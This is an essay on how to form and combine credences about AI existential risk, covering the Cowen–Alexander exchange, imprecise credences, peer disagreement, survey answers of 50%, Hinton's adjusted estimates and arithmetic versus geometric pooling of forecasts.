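Alexander was replying to an essay that the economist Tyler Cowen had published on his blog Marginal Revolution in March 2023. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era foresaw what they would bring, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI. He answers people who predict disaster with "radical agnosticism", the view that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and thinks we should go ahead with AI.

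Alexander calls it the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what the aliens wanted, but few people would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do, only one of which is killing everyone, would not justify putting the risk at 1%, because someone else could list two hundred and get 0.5%.

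This is a good objection to one step in Cowen's essay. Each detailed story about how AI might destroy humanity may well be unlikely, but "AI causes a permanent disaster" covers every story that ends that way. If there were a hundred equally likely futures and thirty ended in disaster, each would have a probability of 1%, but the risk of disaster would be 30%. To get from "every scenario is unlikely" to "disaster is unlikely", Cowen would have to show that few scenarios end badly, and he can't do that by appealing to ignorance.

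But Alexander's summary leaves out part of the case for going ahead. To the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land, Cowen answers that people can't avoid radical uncertainty by not building AI, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He also expects large benefits from AI, doubts that countries could agree to stop, and supports work on alignment, some of which he has funded. One can reject all of this, but it is an argument about the alternatives and doesn't depend on the idea that ignorance makes us safe.

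Cowen is also right to be suspicious of how people talk themselves into pessimism. He points out that destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments by which a society survives. The AI researchers who gave a higher probability when the question specified a loss of control may have made this kind of mistake. That would be a reason to lower an estimate based on vivid stories, but we still wouldn't know by how much.

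Alexander's own rule for ignorance has the same problem he finds in the list of a hundred futures, which is that the answer depends on how you divide the possibilities. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it 50%. But suppose someone tells you that every bloxor is either greeblic, snerpish or mimbular. You still have no idea what any of these words mean, yet 50% no longer looks like the obvious answer. He is more convincing when he adds that anyone with a different figure has to present a specific case for it. That applies to his own credence of 33% as much as to Cowen's "distant possibility", because uncertainty alone supports neither.

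### A credence of a third without a risk of a third

Someone could reach a figure like Alexander's without thinking that the danger is moderate. Suppose she thinks that the world is one of two kinds. In the first, advanced AI is very hard to control, and the chance of disaster is 80%. In the second, ordinary engineering is enough, and the chance is 1%. She can't tell which world she lives in, but leans toward the second and gives it 60%. Her credence in disaster is

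0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.326,

or about 33%.

"Chance" here means how likely the disaster is given how the world works, regardless of what anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general rule she used, which is to multiply each possible chance by your credence that it is the true one and add up the results. Philosophers disagree about whether one-off events such as an AI disaster have chances in the strict sense. Readers who doubt that they do can treat the 80% and the 1% as how confident a well-informed person would be of disaster after learning how hard AI is to control.

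The chance isn't close to a third in either world. If she tells a journalist that she puts the risk at 33%, she reports her credence accurately, but if he then writes that she considers the risk moderate, he attributes to her a claim that she is certain is false. So the evidence can justify a middling credence even if the danger is certainly either very large or very small.

A colleague who is sure the chance is 33% gives the same number as she does, but they'll respond differently to news. Suppose a new method for controlling AI passes a test it would be four times as likely to pass in the safe world as in the dangerous one. Her odds of being in the dangerous world fall from 2:3 to 1:6, and her credence in disaster falls from 33% to about 12%. Her colleague isn't dividing his credence between two worlds, so the same test leaves him at 33%.

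### Ranges of credence and suspended judgement

The 40% in this example is a guess. If she can say only that her credence in the dangerous world is between 10% and 70%, her credence in disaster is between about 9% and 56%. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and usually represent it as a set of probability functions, all of which she treats as compatible with her evidence.

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, defends imprecise credences on the ground that vague evidence doesn't support precise numbers. If one coin has landed heads on half of ten thousand tosses and a second coin has a completely unknown bias, you might say 50% for heads on the next toss of either, even though you know a lot about the first coin and almost nothing about the second. You can record that difference by giving the first coin a single point and the second a wide interval, but not by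 giving both a precise credence of 50%.

In a 2010 paper, *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Adam Elga objects that people with imprecise credences can make foolish choices. Suppose you are offered two bets, one right after the other. The first costs you $10 if some claim is true and pays you $15 if it is false. The second pays you $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a precise credence will want at least one of them, since the first is favourable at any credence below 60% and the second at any credence above 40%. But someone whose credence ranges from 10% to 80% could find neither bet clearly good or clearly bad, turn down both and miss out on a guaranteed $5.

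Defenders of ranges reply that she should consider the bets together and see that taking both is better than taking neither. Elga answers that her decision about the second bet would then depend on whether she had turned down the first, even though that doesn't change what the second bet pays. The dispute is unresolved, but neither side has to accept that an ignorant person's credence is 50%. Elga thinks it should be some precise number, and Joyce would let it be a range.

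Jane Friedman argued in 2013 that suspending judgement can't simply be having a middling credence. Suppose you have no evidence about ten unrelated claims, and you suspend judgement about each of them. It seems reasonable to also suspend judgement about whether all ten are true. But if each has a probability of 50% and they are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. So you can suspend judgement about something while your credence in it is very close to zero. A critic might say that you ought to disbelieve something at 1 in 1,024, but you have no more evidence against the ten claims together than against any one of them.

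*Jamesian epistemology formalised* gives another reason to distinguish suspending judgement from having a credence of 50%. It assigns a reward R to being right and a penalty W to being wrong, while suspending judgement scores zero. If W is greater than R, belief scores at least as well as suspension on average only when the probability is at least W/(R + W), and disbelief only when it is at most R/(R + W). With R = 1 and W = 2, these limits are two thirds and one third. If being wrong is nine times as bad as being right is good, the limits are 90% and 10%, and people with credences of 15%, 50% and 85% should all suspend judgement. Someone who says "I have no view on whether AI will destroy us" could therefore hold any of these credences.

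### When people say 50% and mean "I don't know"

People who answer surveys don't always distinguish not knowing from a 50% chance. In several surveys about the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking, the answers showed a suspicious "blip" at 50. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) reports two studies of where it came from. The blip appeared when respondents had to write down a number but vanished when they chose from a scale that displayed the possible answers. The researchers concluded that some people had written "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea.

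Later research treats such answers as a problem for anyone who relies on surveys. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, looked for ways to redistribute the excess 50s to other values. *What can we learn from the fifties?* describes economists who study people's expectations as "particularly embarrassed" by the large number of 50% answers, some of which are probably uninformative.

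A few answers of 50% that mean "no idea" could noticeably raise an average estimate of AI risk. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the question that set no deadline and defined the cause broadly had a mean answer of 16.2%. If, for illustration, one respondent in ten had written 50 to mean "no idea", leaving those answers out would lower the mean to about 12.4%. Such answers would affect the median of 5% much less, and a median that low also shows that most of these researchers did not use 50% to mean that they didn't know. It is easier to suspect that the Harvard audience's 40–60% answers meant "no idea".

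In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. A survey about AI could easily include the same follow-up to separate estimates from answers that mean "I don't know."

Uncertainty also affects people who do mean their number as a probability. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) ran online experiments with more than 3,000 participants to study what people do when they doubt their own reasoning. In one experiment, 500 people saw two bags containing different mixtures of red and blue balls. A computer chose a bag, with known odds, and drew one or more balls from it. Participants gave the probability that it was bag A, then said how certain they were that the best possible answer was within one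 percentage point of theirs. They expressed at least some doubt in 93% of cases.

The more participants doubted their answers, the less those answers followed the evidence. When the correct probability rose by 10 points, participants with no doubts raised their answers by about 7 points on average, while those who were 50% certain raised theirs by about 5. Enke and Graeber's fitted line implies that when the correct answer was 95%, participants with no doubts said about 87% and those who were 50% certain said about 73%. When the correct answer was 5%, the two groups said about 23% and 28%, so even participants with no doubts were far too high on average.

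Doubt seems to cause some of this drift. When Enke and Graeber made the task harder by replacing plain numbers with arithmetic expressions, participants' uncertainty about their answers rose by 48% and their answers moved further toward the middle. The researchers model each answer as a mixture of the correct probability and a default that a person would give without thinking, and they estimate that the default is very close to 50% for these tasks. In further experiments, they increased the number of possibilities from two to ten to test whether the default depends on that number, as the principle of indifference would suggest. The results were mixed.

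Forecasts about the real world showed the same pattern. Enke and Graeber asked 1,000 people to estimate the chance that $100 invested in the American stock market would be worth less than a given amount a year later. Those who were less certain of their estimates gave ones closer to 50%, whether the historical frequency was high or low.

Drift toward 50% is much harder to detect in estimates of AI risk because there is no historical frequency to compare them with. For example, if people put 80% of the weight on what their evidence supports and 20% on a default of 50%, someone whose evidence supports 1% would say about 11%, and someone whose evidence supports 95% would say 86%. At most AI conferences, 11% would pass for a balanced estimate, but nearly all of it would come from the default.

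## Should disagreement among informed people move you toward the middle?

Feeling unsure is a poor reason to move your estimate toward 50%, but other people's opinions can be a better one. Suppose you put the risk of an AI disaster at 2%, and someone who has read the same papers just as carefully puts it at 40%. At least one of you has probably misjudged the evidence, and you can't assume it was the other person.

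### Splitting the bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who agree to split a restaurant bill evenly and add a 20% tip. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times before, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely to be right.

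Philosophers call people like these epistemic peers. On the equal weight view, you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own when you disagree. Elga (2007) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that any other policy leads to absurd results. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of close horse races without ever hearing the official results, and whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about seventy, and you would conclude that you are the better judge, even though you have learned only that the two of you often disagree.

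The view does let you dismiss some answers. If the friend at the restaurant says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks you can stay confident in your $43. He requires only that your reason for thinking the other person made the mistake be independent of the reasoning in dispute. "I got $43, so she must be wrong" fails this test, but you pass it if you have checked your answer against the total and she evidently hasn't, because that check is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. Similarly, a sceptic about AI risk can't discount a worried colleague's estimate on the grounds that the risk is low, but he can if he finds that she added two probabilities she should have multiplied.

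### Kelly's objection

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks the equal weight view gives no weight to the evidence both people started with. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, and one arrives at a credence of 0.8 and the other at 0.2. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Suppose also that the evidence supports 0.2, so the first person badly overestimated it. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who judged the evidence correctly should move as far as the person who misjudged it.

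On his total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that able people read it differently. In this example, the person at 0.2 should move up somewhat but stay below 0.5. *Formulating Theories of Peer Disagreement*, a 2011 blog post, points out that someone who holds this view can give the two opinions equal weight and still think there is other evidence to consider.

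Kelly also describes two peers whose evidence supports a credence of 0.3 but who both misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. Under the equal weight view, they should both move to 0.8, and that credence would then be reasonable. It seems too easy for two people who misread their evidence to reach a reasonable credence just by averaging their answers.

Kelly's view is hard to use because, as he accepts, bad reasoning can feel just like good reasoning to the person doing it. In another of his examples, a mathematician finds a valid proof, and one colleague after another independently declares it unsound. Kelly thinks she should become less confident, even though she is right. So his view doesn't allow a confident person to ignore everyone else.

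*More hope for conciliationism* reports that philosophers have given views like Elga's and Christensen's "largely negative attention" since the early debate. On AI risk, though, those views are closer to Kelly's than that suggests. Kelly holds that other people's opinions count for more when there are many of them, when they are independent, and when the original evidence is thin. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, and most of the arguments about one are indirect, so even on Kelly's view an informed person should adjust their estimate quite a lot in response to other people's opinions, if those opinions are independent.

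### Why equal weight is different from averaging

Elga writes that the equal weight view "does not in general call for simply averaging". He asks you to set aside your reasoning about the question and estimate your chance of being right if you and this person disagreed under these conditions. Suppose you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you expect her to be the mistaken one in 80% of your disagreements on hot days. When such a disagreement happens, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong.

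Averaging also has a mathematical problem, which Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the “Equal Weight View”?*, demonstrate with an example about two unnamed claims. Here are their numbers, with a cold front and rain as the claims:

| Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold front and rain | 10% | 55% | 32.5% |
| Cold front, no rain | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Rain, no cold front | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
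| Neither | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |

Suppose the forecasters average their probabilities and then learn that the front has arrived. Their shared credence in rain becomes 32.5 divided by 55, or about 59%. If they learn about the front first, A's credence in rain becomes 33% and B's becomes 69%, which average to 51%. They have the same information either way, so the order shouldn't matter.

Averaging two people's estimates for each step of an argument about AI risk can produce a total risk that neither of them believes. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance that AI able to outperform people arrives this century and a 10% chance of disaster if it does. Another gives 10% and 90%. If a disaster requires such AI, both put the total risk at 9%. But if they split the difference on each step, they get 50% times 50%, or 25%, nearly three times what either believes.

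Jehle and Fitelson also consider rules that only come close to averaging. These can avoid the inconsistency, but the two peers can't always reach exact agreement while moving equally far. McCutcheon disputes their argument in *Difference-splitting and the Equal Weight View*. He accepts that someone who always splits the difference is prone to inconsistency over time, but notes that in special cases splitting the difference comes close to what ideal reasoning requires.

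The economist Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people can't continue to disagree if they start with the same prior probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge among them (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). The theorem doesn't require them to agree at the midpoint, and Bostrom and his co-authors call the assumption of identical starting probabilities "problematic". People who disagree about AI often start with very different ideas of how likely an AI disaster could be.

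### Are the two camps peers?

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction by AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts know more about the subject, while the superforecasters have better forecasting records. Elga says you count someone as a peer if you think you are both equally likely to be mistaken when you disagree. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions that could show whether the two groups are equally likely to be mistaken here.

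If we treat the two groups as peers anyway, the midpoint between their estimates is about 1.7% when calculated in percentages and about 1.1% when calculated in odds. Both are close to zero, so a compromise between the groups doesn't support a middling estimate. To get one, you would have to include people with much higher estimates and then decide whether they are peers too.

Elga thinks peers are rare on questions closely connected to many others. His example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, when a fetus can feel pain and whether rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it. On Elga's view, Beth is therefore not Ann's peer on this question, however intelligent and well informed Beth is.

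Disagreements about AI risk also involve disagreements about related questions. Someone with a p(doom) of 60% may think that a sceptic is also wrong about how fast AI will improve, whether capable systems will seek power and whether companies will notice problems in time. The sceptic may think the same about her. By Elga's standard, neither has to treat the other as a peer, so neither has to move toward the middle.

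That seems too convenient for both of them. Elga considers the objection that Ann should treat the whole cluster of issues as one big disagreement and set all of it aside. He answers that she would then have too little of her outlook left to have a definite opinion of Beth's reliability. This may be true of abortion, but people who disagree about AI still have a lot in common. They can compare earlier predictions about AI and see who gave up a bad argument when someone refuted it. The more they can learn about each other this way, the less excuse they have for keeping their views unchanged.

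### Counting heads

Even among peers, counting how many hold a view can mislead. Kelly takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident, and thought students had found their own teachers' reasons especially persuasive. Kelly concludes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". A student who simply believes what her teacher believes may be quite reliable, but her opinion adds no further evidence to the teacher's.

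Suppose twenty people estimate the risk from AI. Fifteen took a figure of 40% from the same book, and five independently arrived at 4%. The average of all twenty is 31%. If we count the book as one opinion, the average is 10%. The right answer may be somewhere in between, because readers who checked the book's argument and found no mistake provide some evidence that it is sound, unlike those who just repeated its number. The same correction applies to sceptics who all got their view from one prominent critic.

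Selection causes a different problem. Imagine that 1,000 people examine the case for an AI disaster, and the 50 who find it convincing go to work on AI safety. A survey of the field would find that all 50 are worried. If 500 had been convinced and joined the field instead, the survey would also find that everyone was worried, even though the case had persuaded 50% of the people who examined it rather than 5%. To judge how persuasive the case is, we need to know how many people examined it and were not convinced.

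Bostrom and his co-authors show that when many people estimate something with random errors, the average tends to be close to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to be too high, and by more as the group grows. This happens even if no one is biased. They apply this to decisions that one person can take alone, such as publishing dangerous research. If the people with the highest estimates of AI risk are the most likely to join the field, their estimates will tend to be too high for the same reason. The people who are most optimistic about AI may also be the most likely to build it, in which case they will tend to underestimate the risk.

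*Ingroup deference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that members of a community move toward outsiders' beliefs on a question if they learn that the community's own beliefs about it were unusual from the beginning. That is good advice for someone whose colleagues were worried about AI before they had studied it. It is less useful if their colleagues became worried as a result of studying it, because outsiders may not have studied it.

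### How modest should you be?

Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) goes much further than giving a peer equal weight. He argues that your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other peer, and for almost nothing against people who know the subject better. He compares a layperson's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, since you learn nothing more about the time from the sundial once you have read the clock.

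He expects people to reply that the experts are biased, and he answers by asking, "How are you better?" If ideology distorts economics, for example, it probably distorts the opinions of amateur economists too, and they know less. If AI researchers have a financial interest in playing down the danger, that is a reason to trust them less, but it doesn't make an outside critic more reliable than they are.

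Lewis's rule is to believe the experts when they agree, even if their view is extreme, and to have little confidence in any answer when they are divided. It therefore doesn't favour the middle as such. He adds that when experts gather in opposing camps, intermediate positions become less plausible because few experts hold them. So a modest person, too, can have a middling credence while doubting that the danger is moderate.

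*Common sense as a prior*, by Nick Beckstead, recommends a less demanding form of modesty. You start from the opinions of a broad group of trustworthy people, which he calls elite common sense, and update on new evidence in ways that they would accept. Suppose they give a claim odds of 1:100, and you find evidence that you think is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By your standards the odds are now even, but Beckstead would have you move that far only if they would also judge the evidence to be that strong. So you can disagree with their current views on AI, as long as you have good reason to believe that your evidence would persuade them.

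A critic can object that the answer depends on who counts as elite. Leading AI researchers, economists and senior officials would give different starting points, so someone could pick whichever group already agreed with him. Beckstead guards against this by impartially combining the views of trustworthy people from many fields, which makes it harder to choose a group because of what it concludes. But a group that broad will include many people who have never thought about AI risk.

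Yudkowsky criticized modesty in a 2017 book. He argues that institutions and expert communities often fail for reasons an outsider can identify, because the people in them have no incentive to get the answer right. He also suspects that modesty is popular partly because of self-doubt and feelings about social status, though he thinks people should answer the arguments for modesty before speculating about why others accept it.

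In the discussion under the Effective Altruism Forum version of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis replies that Yudkowsky's position holds only if there are many questions on which experts are unreliable enough for a careful outsider to beat them, and outsiders can tell which questions those are. Lewis thinks a record of successes would be the best evidence for this, and he finds Yudkowsky's record weak. By his account, the main examples in Yudkowsky's book are a criticism of Japan's central bank, which Yudkowsky had taken from a recognised authority, and a medical treatment that worked for one person. Another participant thought that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record, and counted it as evidence against modesty.

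Lewis did credit them with "one big win", which was AI. Because they took AI seriously before most experts did, their views on it deserve some extra weight. But they could have been right that AI would become powerful and still be wrong about how likely it is to kill everyone.

### Hinton's two figures

In 2024, Hinton lowered his estimate from above 50% to 10–20% to account for other people's opinions, which is roughly what Lewis recommends. This adjustment is justified if those who disagree with him have thought about the same evidence and are about as likely as he is to judge it correctly, even if they have no evidence he lacks.

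His adjustment is large. If his own view is exactly 50%, averaging it with that of one peer who put the risk at zero would only bring him down to 25%. He would reach 15% by averaging percentages with a group whose typical estimate is 5% if he gave his own view a little over a fifth of the weight. That weighting is reasonable if he knows many able people who reached low estimates independently, but it moves him too far if most of them are repeating one another. He described the lower figure as taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know", and his acquaintances are not a random sample of informed people.

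When someone else uses an adjusted figure, they can count the same opinions twice. Suppose Hinton's own view is 50% and each of four colleagues independently thinks 5%. Hinton announces the average of the five, 14%, as his estimate. A journalist who doesn't know how he got it then averages his 14% with the colleagues' four estimates of 5%, and gets 6.8%. Hinton's own judgement should have had a fifth of the weight, but it has a twenty-fifth, because the colleagues' opinions count once inside his figure and again on their own.

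The error can also raise an estimate. In an example from Lewis, Adam's credence in some claim is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. She adjusts for Adam's opinion and reports 0.6. Charlie averages his own 0.4 with Adam's 0.8 and Beatrice's reported 0.6, and gets 0.6. If he had used Beatrice's original 0.4, he would have got about 0.53.

If everyone adjusts, the average may be right, but the agreement is misleading. Hinton and his four colleagues would all announce 14%, and a listener might think that five people had independently reached the same number. One forum commenter compares this to herding among pollsters, whose polls become less informative as a group when they adjust their results to match each other's.

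### Deferring at a discount

People outside the field sometimes make a similar adjustment in the opposite direction. In a forum discussion of whether social pressure inflates estimates of AI risk, one commenter described "deferring at a discount" to people who know a lot about AI and are very worried. The commenter found their arguments fairly persuasive and settled on a probability lower than theirs but still substantial, then cut it to close to 5% because of concerns about selection and social pressure.

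Giving some weight to experts who disagree with you can be sensible. Suppose the worried experts put the risk at 40%, and without them you would say 1%. If you think there is a 10% chance that they are right rather than you, your credence should be 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1%, or 4.9%. But the result depends almost entirely on how likely you think they are to be right. If you gave them only a 1% chance, you would get about 1.4%.

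Another participant asked why people settle on 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000, and suspected that many use 5% to mean that they can't rule the disaster out. One way to tell is to ask them to explain the number. Someone who reached it by lowering the experts' estimate should be able to say roughly how much they trust the experts and what would increase that trust. Their own estimate should rise if they learn that most people who study the arguments end up worried, including those who began as sceptics.

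If you average your estimate with an expert's, you also need to know whether the expert has already adjusted for other people's views. If your own estimate is 1% and you give it 90% weight, with 10% on Hinton's, his personal view of 50% gives you 5.9%, but his adjusted figure of 15% gives you 2.4%. Using the adjusted figure counts the sceptics twice, because he has already allowed for them. An expert who expects this double counting might be tempted to exaggerate, though someone who replied in the discussion saw no sign of that.

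### Giving both numbers

The simplest remedy is for people to report two estimates, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one adjusted for everyone else's views. Some forum members call these an "impression" and a "belief". Lewis thinks the impression is usually more helpful to publish, because others can combine it with their own. One commenter would prefer people to state both, and worries that calls for modesty will lead them to publish only the belief.

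Another commenter simulated the trade-off with a crowd guessing a cow's weight, in which each person combined their own observation with the average of the guesses so far. In these unpublished simulations, individuals were most accurate when the crowd's average made up about 78% of their guess, but the more they deferred, the more slowly that average approached the true weight. The exact percentage depends on the assumptions, but the result shows why someone might defer when making a decision and report an unadjusted estimate when answering a survey.

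People can't completely separate their own judgment from other people's views, since most of what they know about AI comes from others. But a survey could ask respondents what estimate they would give if they had heard the arguments but no one else's numbers, and then what they believe all things considered. Researchers could combine the first answers and compare them with the second to see how far people had moved and in which direction. Readers who saw Hinton's two figures in different places would also be less likely to conclude that he had become less worried about AI.

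## Combining forecasts: what averaging can and cannot do

Even if people published unadjusted estimates, someone would still have to combine them. The usual method is averaging, and the accuracy of averages is one of the better arguments for a middling estimate of AI risk. A short piece of algebra shows that an average has an advantage over the individual estimates, but the advantage is narrower than it sounds.

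### The averaging identity

Suppose several people each give a probability for the same event. Call a person's forecast f, the mean of all the forecasts m, and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Each person's error is their distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the outcome:

f − y = (f − m) + (m − y).

Squaring both sides and averaging over everyone gives

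average of (f − y)² = average of (f − m)² + 2(m − y) × average of (f − m) + (m − y)².

The average of (f − m) is zero, because the people above the mean and the people below it cancel out. Dropping that term and rearranging the rest gives

(m − y)² = average of (f − y)² − average of (f − m)².

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Variance can't be negative, so the mean forecast's squared error is never larger than the individual average, and the gap grows as the forecasters disagree more.

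If three people put the chance of an AI disaster at 1%, 5% and 30%, the mean forecast is 12%. If there is no disaster, their squared errors are 0.0001, 0.0025 and 0.09, which average about 0.0309. The mean forecast's squared error is 0.0144, which equals that average minus the variance of the three forecasts, about 0.0165. The mean forecast therefore does better than the average but much worse than the person who said 1%. If the disaster happens, the mean forecast's squared error is 0.774, compared with an average of 0.791, and the person who said 30% does best with 0.49.

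On a single yes-or-no question, at least one forecaster always beats the mean forecast unless they all agree. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so the forecast closest to it has a smaller error than the mean. The mean can beat every forecaster only over several questions, where different people are closest on different ones. Suppose Ana gives 90% to an event that happens and 50% to one that does not, and Ben gives them 50% and 10%. Each has an average squared error of 0.13. Their mean forecasts are 70% and 30%, with an average squared error of 0.09.

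Because extinction is a single question, the identity guarantees only that the mean forecast will have a smaller squared error than you could expect from picking one member of the group at random. This would be true even if everyone had chosen their number by rolling dice.

### Bracketing and shared bias

Averaging helps most when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll call bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. Suppose one person expects a technology in 2030, another expects it in 2050, and it arrives in 2044. They miss by 14 and 6 years, or 10 on average, but the midpoint of 2040 misses by only 4.

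When two forecasts are both too low or both too high, their midpoint misses by the average of their two misses. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it cost $7.50. The midpoint, $4.00, was off by $3.50, which is the average of the superforecasters' miss of $3.00 and the experts' miss of $4.00.

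Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the truth plus random error plus a constant bias. Averaging reduces the random error but leaves any shared bias. If 100 people make independent random errors of around 20 points and all tend to guess 10 points too high, averaging cuts the random error to about 2 points but leaves the 10-point bias. A survey that asks for percentages may have this problem. If the format leads everyone to write too large a number, adding respondents won't correct it.

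### People tend to average too little

Experiments mostly suggest that people don't like averages, as they presumably would if they had a general bias toward the middle of other people's opinions. Many of Larrick and Soll's participants wrongly thought that averaging two people's estimates would do no better, on the whole, than picking one at random. They made this mistake less often when bracketing was more frequent or easier to see. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) describes people as reluctant to use averaged judgments and more inclined to rely on an expert. It recommends averaging a small group instead of the whole panel. In four studies, participants found this approach appealing, and it was usually at least as accurate as averaging the whole panel.

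People also treat their own opinions differently from other people's. In an experiment from *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants usually averaged when combining other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, even though they received the same feedback about the estimates' accuracy. In other experiments on advice, people gave about 70% of the weight to their own opinion and 30% to an equally qualified adviser's.

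This is fairly good evidence against a universal pull toward the middle of the opinions people hear. It is compatible with Enke and Graeber's finding that people who doubt their own reasoning drift toward 50%, since the middle of the scale may be far from what anyone else thinks. It also suggests that a journalist with no view on AI risk is more likely than a researcher who already has one to average five experts' estimates, though this is only a guess because none of these experiments was about AI.

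### Arithmetic and geometric pooling

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a fixed rule, and the choice of rule can greatly change the result. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% in a group worried about AI and 0.12% in a group of sceptics. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 10.1%. The ratio midpoint used earlier for LeCun and Yudkowsky is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 0.25 and about 0.0012, and the square root of their product is about 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

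The arithmetic mean here depends almost entirely on the worried group. If the sceptics had said 0.0012%, a hundred times less, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.17%. The arithmetic mean therefore barely reflects the difference between "very unlikely" and "practically impossible", which may be most of what a sceptic wants to convey.

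The arithmetic mean is the right rule if you think one of the estimates is correct and don't know which. The woman who was unsure whether she lived in a world with an 80% chance of disaster or a 1% chance took a weighted arithmetic mean, the only rule that suited her purpose. Arithmetic means for separate outcomes also add up to the arithmetic mean of the totals. Suppose one person gives extinction 19% and permanent disempowerment 1%, and another gives them 1% and 19%. Both put the total at 20%, and the arithmetic mean is 10% for each outcome, which also adds up to 20%. Pooling the odds of each outcome separately gives 4.6% for each, or about 9% in total.

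People who prefer the geometric mean of odds usually treat each estimate as a summary of evidence. One attraction of this method is that it avoids a problem Jehle and Fitelson found with arithmetic averaging, which is that the result depends on whether forecasters pool their estimates before or after learning something. Suppose both groups see a test result and agree that it is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The geometric rule gives a pooled probability of 14.8% whether they pool before or after seeing the result. The arithmetic rule gives 53% if they pool before and 36% if they pool after.

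A defender of the arithmetic mean has a good reply to this, which is to give more weight to the group that better predicted the test result. Suppose the result has a probability of 50% if a catastrophe is coming and 5% if it is not. The worried group would have given the result a 14% chance, and the sceptics about 5%. Weighting the groups in proportion to those chances gives the worried group about 73% of the weight and the sceptics 27%. With those weights, averaging the updated estimates also gives 53%. The order mattered only because the simple average still weighted the groups equally after one had made the better prediction.

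Each rule can also give one person too much influence. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, and several people in the 2022 tournament gave that answer. With the arithmetic mean, one person at 90% in a group of ten keeps the result at 9% or above, even if the other nine answer zero.

On ordinary forecasting questions, the geometric rule seems to do slightly better. In an informal comparison on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the arithmetic mean 0.138 (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule, lowering even the arithmetic mean's score to 0.122. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude in *Opinion Pooling*, a 2024 survey of the field, that no rule suits every purpose and that each gives up some property people want.

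### A dispute over 1.6% and 9.65%

The headline estimate of one well-known AI risk model depended on which average it used. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, combined survey answers about the separate steps to a catastrophe into a large set of artificial forecasts. The geometric mean of their odds gave a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, while the arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%.

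A commenter on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk* argued that 1.6% was the wrong number to bet on. He described a game in which your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and you consider the two equally likely. You can press a button that pays $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. The arithmetic mean of the chances is 25%, which makes pressing the button worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, which would make pressing it lose you about $11 on average. If you could play many such games, pressing the button every time would make you money, so you should go by the 25%.

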